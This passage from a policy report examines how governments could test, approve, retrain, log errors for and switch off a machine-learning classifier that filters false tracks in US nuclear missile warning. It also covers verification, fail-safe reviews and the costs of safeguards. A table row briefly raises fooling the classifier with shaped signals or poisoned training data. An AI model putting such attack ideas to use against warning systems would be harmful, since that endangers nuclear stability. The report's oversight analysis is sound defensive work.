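An exemption for safety tools would not settle the matter, because supporters of the false-track classifier consider it a safety tool. It may be better to distinguish components that add information from those that remove it. States could allow software that labels tracks, points out disagreements between sensors or flags a possible fault, and require separate approval for anything that hides a track or blocks a message. Automatic error checks on messages would need an exception. This approach would keep many of the benefits, though a wrong label could still mislead people who see it.

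### What rivals could check

Saltini warns that even if every nuclear power promised to leave the final say to humans, there would be no simple way to verify it. Arms inspectors have been able to count missiles and warheads under past treaties because these are physical objects that take time to build or move. A classifier is a file, so a warning centre could replace it the day after an inspection without changing anything visible from a satellite.

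Cryptography could help with part of the problem. A government could give its rival a hash, a short code calculated from the software file, without revealing how the classifier worked. If the government later had to show the file to an agreed inspector, the inspector could use the hash to confirm that it was the same file. The check would not prove that the warning centre was running that file, and every software update would need a new hash.

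What missiles and forces do is easier to check than what software does. Crisis hotlines, missile launch notifications, advance notice of major exercises, lower readiness and data exchanges don't require seeing a rival's code. The European Leadership Network lists the first four among the measures that governments already know how to use. The *Nuclear Risk Reduction Illustrative Compendium* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, includes data exchanges and many of the measures on the network's list.

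A country can partly verify its rival's promise to announce missile tests, because its satellites can detect a launch that was not announced. The notice also gives warning crews information that a track classifier lacks, although the Norwegian rocket of 1995 showed that it has to reach the right people. Crews could not treat a notice as proof that a launch was harmless, because an attacker could announce a test as cover, but they could compare the announced time, place and direction with what their sensors recorded.

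Lower readiness, as in Podvig's plan to keep missiles off alert most of the time, limits the consequences of an error whatever its cause. Inspectors would also find it easier to check that a country stored its warheads away from its missiles than to examine a neural network.

Governments could also tell each other whether software may hide tracks, whether infrared and radar crews make separate assessments, and who must approve a rise in readiness. The resolution already asks nuclear powers to report voluntarily to international forums on how they put human control into practice. Foreign governments could not verify most of this information, but domestic auditors could, and specific answers would give officials something to ask about over a hotline.

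Past false alarms may be the easiest thing to share. Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report on the American false alarms is a precedent. A similar report on a classifier could explain an error and its cause after engineers had fixed it, without the details that would help an enemy reproduce it.

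## Testing, approving and reviewing a component

International pledges put few limits on track classifiers, so the governments that use them have to set most of the controls. For the Space Force's false-track classifier, officials have to decide how many errors to accept, who tests and approves the software, what happens when engineers retrain it, how to record its mistakes and who may switch it off. Existing US rules bear on most of these decisions, but they were written mainly for weapons or for AI in general.

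### Who sets the error rates?

The public standard for errors in missile warning gives no numerical limits. According to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit for Congress, the Pentagon calls missile warning a "no-fail mission" that must provide "timely, continuous, and unambiguous" information. No classifier can guarantee that, so a usable requirement would set one limit for false tracks and another for missed missiles, and state the conditions for each, such as the type of missile and the size of the attack. Classified documents may contain such limits.

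The people who rely on a warning system may have little say in it. GAO examined the Space Development Agency, which is building a constellation of at least 300 to 500 low-orbit satellites, partly for missile warning. Combatant commands told GAO that they had too little insight into how the agency defined its requirements or whether it would deliver what it planned.

That finding is about satellites, but the false-track classifier could have the same problem. The classifier came out of an innovation contest, and no public account mentions a command setting its miss rate. If no command did, the developers in effect set the rate when they chose the threshold.

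### Who holds the test data?

A test is fair only if the developers have not already seen the answers. It is not public who held the tracks for the final test of Northrop Grumman's classifier. The Space Force could withhold part of its archive of past tracks from the contractor, or test on events recorded after the contractor hands over the software. At five real events a month, the second method would supply 60 missiles in a year. If the classifier missed none of them, the rule of three would show only that its miss rate was below about 5%, but nobody could have trained it on those missiles.

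Testers also have to limit how often they reuse a test. If a contractor learns which tracks a version got wrong and corrects for them, those tracks no longer measure how the software handles new cases.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers advice on testing AI-enabled systems. A companion guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) lists the policies that apply to testing. One of them, Instruction 5000.61, covers whether a simulation is accurate enough for its purpose. This check is essential for a component trained on simulated nuclear attacks.

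President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, directs defence and intelligence agencies to start exchanging AI data and models. This could give testers more examples, but they would have to keep the final test tracks out of the exchange.

### Who approves it?

Strategic Command has in the past certified an infrared missile-warning sensor together with its ground systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, said the certification meant the sensor had shown it could provide "timely, accurate, and unambiguous warning data". The magazine also reported that, before a later satellite was launched, crews in Boulder, Colorado, spent months testing ground software to make sure they could tell whether the satellite's warning functions were working.

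The Space Force also has a step called operational acceptance, in which an approval authority judges that a new system can support its mission. According to Military Embedded Systems, a hardened version of the satellites' ground system passed this step on 25 April 2025. Space Systems Command says the system helps provide a capability with "a vital role" in US nuclear command and control. This makes it hard to argue that a classifier in a satellite ground system is outside NC3.

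These approvals cover whole systems, and a system can pass while one component has a serious weakness. For example, a filter that removes doubtful tracks makes the remaining ones look less ambiguous, even if it has removed a missile's track.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) could help because it sets procedures for operational testing (testing under realistic conditions) of AI-enabled systems, including those that are not weapons. Public documents do not show whether the Space Force applied the manual to FORGE, or whether adding a classifier to a certified ground system requires a new certification.

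### What happens after retraining?

The clearest retesting rule is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. When engineers change a system after its initial operational tests, they must test it again to check that its safety features still work. But the directive applies to weapon systems, and a track classifier doesn't select or fire at anything. The rule would therefore cover software that classifies targets for a Patriot battery but not software that warns of a nuclear attack.

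Frequent updates also leave little time to collect evidence on each version. SciTec promised four more major deliveries of FORGE in 24 months, about one every six months. At five real events a month, each version would process about 30 missiles before the next version replaced it. Even if a version detected all 30, its miss rate could still be as high as 10%.

The Space Development Agency plans to order a new generation of satellites every two years and replace each satellite after about five years. Any classifier that uses their data will need retraining, or at least retesting, as the sensors change.

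One basic check is to run the new version on every missile in the archive and reject it if it misses any that the old version caught. This could reveal the side effect that Shaya found with radar images, where new training data for some vehicles made others harder to recognise. The check does not test how the new version would handle a missile that is not in the archive.

Newer Pentagon guidance, which took effect on 8 September, covers software that people write with the help of AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Retraining is a different problem, because it can change a classifier's behaviour without anyone changing a line of code.

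### Who records errors, and who can switch it off?

Recording missed launches as well as false alarms would require checking rejected tracks against known launches. For each error, a useful log would include the software version, the component's score and the threshold. Without the version, engineers could not tell whether retraining had introduced the fault.

The June memorandum defines "AI incident response" to cover technical malfunctions, but none of its public instructions uses the term. It also calls for a classified annex and for a policy on AI in national security systems that includes reporting requirements. Either could require agencies to record a classifier's errors.

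The memorandum is more specific about control, requiring agencies to be able to monitor an AI system and take corrective action. They must also make sure that no company can disable or substantially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor should therefore be unable to switch off the classifier in secret, but it is not public which officer in a warning centre can switch it off.

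The crew on duty could act fastest, but might not know the classifier was failing. Switching it off would also give them about five times as many tracks, possibly in the middle of a crisis, so they would need a fallback they had practised with, such as the previous version.

### Has guidance appeared since 2025?

Some government guidance already applied to AI in NC3 by February 2025. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing was in force, and an October 2024 White House framework, issued under National Security Memorandum-25, barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop that month therefore went too far when they reported that there was no government guidance to manage or constrain AI in NC3. They were right, though, that officials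 had no agreed method for deciding whether a particular AI component belonged in NC3, or for comparing it with a solution that did not use AI.

The 2026 memorandum did not fill this gap and may have widened it. It does not mention nuclear weapons, and it rescinded National Security Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the 2024 framework. Section 1638, the law that makes human control of nuclear use US policy, remains in place.

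President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, but no updated version appears to be public. The classified annex was due the same day, and outsiders cannot tell whether it covers NC3. Standard methods for testing national security AI were due by 3 October. These could affect a classifier more than the directive does, because they are supposed to cover both the first test and how to keep high-security systems reliable after deployment.

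Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum tightens or loosens AI governance. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts it as one of two directives that show a more cautious approach. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) takes the opposite view. The text gives both views some support because it tells agencies to adopt AI faster and also to make it reliable and controllable. It defines robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions", which is close to requiring protection against distribution shift.

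Much will depend on how the Pentagon balances speed against testing. In January the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy whose main aim was faster adoption. A week after the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revised directive "compresses" testing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* urges Congress to write the main safeguards into law, which would make them harder for a later administration to rescind.

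According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, both congressional armed services committees' versions of the defence bill for fiscal 2026 called for AI governance frameworks and teams to assess models. General guidance has grown since early 2025, but there is still no public method for judging a component in nuclear warning.

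### A risk framework written for language models

The policy memo published by the Federation of American Scientists proposes such a method, a standard framework for assessing AI risks. Pentagon policy offices, Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US warheads, would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would then apply it.

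The memo names three main risks: AI that invents facts, people who rely on it too much, and attacks on the software or its data. Most of its examples come from generative AI. The table shows how well the questions behind these risks fit a track classifier.

| Question for a language model | Does it fit a track classifier? | What testers should ask about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Does it invent facts? | No | Which kinds of missile does it reject, and how often? |
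| Can hidden text change its behaviour? | No | Can a shaped signal or altered training data fool it? |
| Do users trust it too much? | Yes | Do crews catch missiles it wrongly labels false? |
| Is it accurate in realistic conditions? | Yes | Does it work with new weapons, large attacks and damaged sensors? |

The memo's list omits some important questions that testers would need to ask about a classifier, such as who set the threshold, whether rejected tracks stay visible and whether a second sensor's software learned from the same data. A component could score well for never inventing facts even though it hid one missile in 50. The framework could still work with separate questions for narrow components. Its proposal to test AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure is useful for both kinds of software.

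The memo also recommends giving DARPA and CDAO seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council or one of its subcommittees. The council brings together senior defence and energy officials to coordinate warheads and the systems that deliver them, and none of its members specialise in AI. Specialists could ask useful questions when the council considers a large programme. But the council is unlikely to consider a track filter in a satellite ground system, especially if it arrives as a software update. Strategic Command is closer to the problem because it depends on the warnings.

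Giving CDAO a leading role has become harder to justify. The memo chose the office because it was responsible for testing AI and overseeing algorithms, but on 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes its job as getting AI tools to the forces "at speed and scale". An office judged on how quickly it delivers software has a reason to approve that software. The Pentagon could give the final assessment to a group that reports to someone else.

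### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes a broader check called a fail-safe review, a comprehensive, independent and periodic assessment of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In the United States, a committee chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, completed one in 1992, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022.

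In September 2026 the initiative called for new reviews in every nuclear-armed state that would take account of AI. It argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. For a classifier, the assumption about adequate testing is the weaker of these two, given the limits of testing.

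A fail-safe review would examine the whole system, so it could find problems that tests of single components miss, such as infrared and radar classifiers trained on data from the same simulator. It could also examine a component that never "decides" anything. A government can order a review without waiting for its rivals to agree.

The initiative's case is mostly about advanced AI, such as agents that plan and act on their own. Reviewers who look only for such systems could miss a small classifier in a ground station. They should start by listing every place where a trained model affects a warning, including software that the contractor doesn't advertise as AI.

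If engineers deliver new software every six months, a review every five years will examine only one version in ten. Reviewers could deal with this by checking the approval process itself, including whether it requires a new review whenever a component's role expands, as the 2026 roundtable recommended.

### Safeguards and their costs

Keeping rejected tracks is the first safeguard to pay for, because several other checks depend on it. Reviewing the roughly 5,200 tracks rejected in a month, at a minute each, would take 87 hours, or about an eighth of the hours needed to staff one post around the clock. The workload would grow in a crisis, and Bono's email trial suggests people look less carefully at cases the software has already cleared. The system could help by returning a rejected track to the main screen whenever another sensor detects something on the same path.

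Engineers can also run a new version beside the old one without giving it any authority. If the two disagreed on 2% of 6,500 tracks a month, analysts would have 130 cases to examine, or about four a day. They could quickly learn how the new version handled ordinary clutter, and they would see any missile that only one version rejected. This requires extra equipment and staff time, and it delays improvements from reaching crews. Two versions trained on the same archive could also both reject the same missile, which the comparison would not reveal.

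A separate path that does not use machine learning would protect better against that kind of shared mistake. For example, a written rule could display any very bright source with a ballistic trajectory, whatever score the classifier gave it. If the rule restored 5% of rejected tracks, crews would have to examine about 260 more each month.

If the classifier misses 1% of missiles, the rule misses 10%, and their errors are unrelated, only 0.1% of missiles will be missed by both. But if the classifier misses only dim missiles that the rule also misses, the second path would catch no additional missiles. The second path also needs its own code and computers, but it would let the government keep comparing the AI with a simpler tool. The 2025 workshop recommended making this kind of comparison before any adoption.

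Testing crews together with the software is probably the most difficult safeguard to do well. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of performance may not match how well a system works in operation. Exercises with deliberate labelling errors can measure how often crews find wrongly rejected missiles, but only with a large sample. If crews find about half, trainers would need 96 such missiles to measure the rate to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. At two per exercise, that would take 48 exercises, and a new version of the classifier could make the result out of date. Using more missiles in each exercise would be faster, but crews would come to expect frequent errors, when in real operations they might be years apart.

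### Can outsiders review a secret system?

A review can be independent without being public. Reviewers need security clearances, access to the original data and an employer outside the programme they are judging. GAO's satellite audit shows that some of this is possible. GAO staff visited seven contractor sites, interviewed officials at three combatant commands and published criticisms, including that the audited agency kept awarding contracts regardless of how its satellites performed. The Pentagon agreed with five of the six recommendations and partly agreed with the other.

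The audit also shows how slow a review can be. It took from October 2023 to January 2026, longer than the 24 months in which SciTec promised its next four deliveries. Its recommendations concern technology, requirements, schedules and costs. These are easier to discuss in public than a classifier's errors, because a list of the missiles that the software tends to miss would be valuable to an attacker.

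Freedom-of-information requests are even slower. The Nautilus Institute obtained Strategic Command's 2011 warning manual in March 2026, about 15 years after the command wrote it. Hayes could use the manual to explain how warning works, but a release that late is no use for overseeing software that changes twice a year.

Governments could publish much more without helping an attacker. The Space Force has already disclosed its ratio of false tracks to real events and the classifier's 80% reduction. It could also disclose whether the software can hide a track, whether it is tested again after retraining, and whether someone outside the programme checks the rejections. Error rates for particular missiles could stay secret. Recent changes may be making such openness less likely. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that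 experts want the renamed Super Intelligence Office to share more information, as CDAO used to.

Only people with clearances can review the secret details, so the public has to rely on them. Their independence is limited if the agency they are reviewing can decide what they see. Congress could reduce that problem by giving a named body, such as GAO, a legal right to examine the rejected tracks, the test results and the error log.
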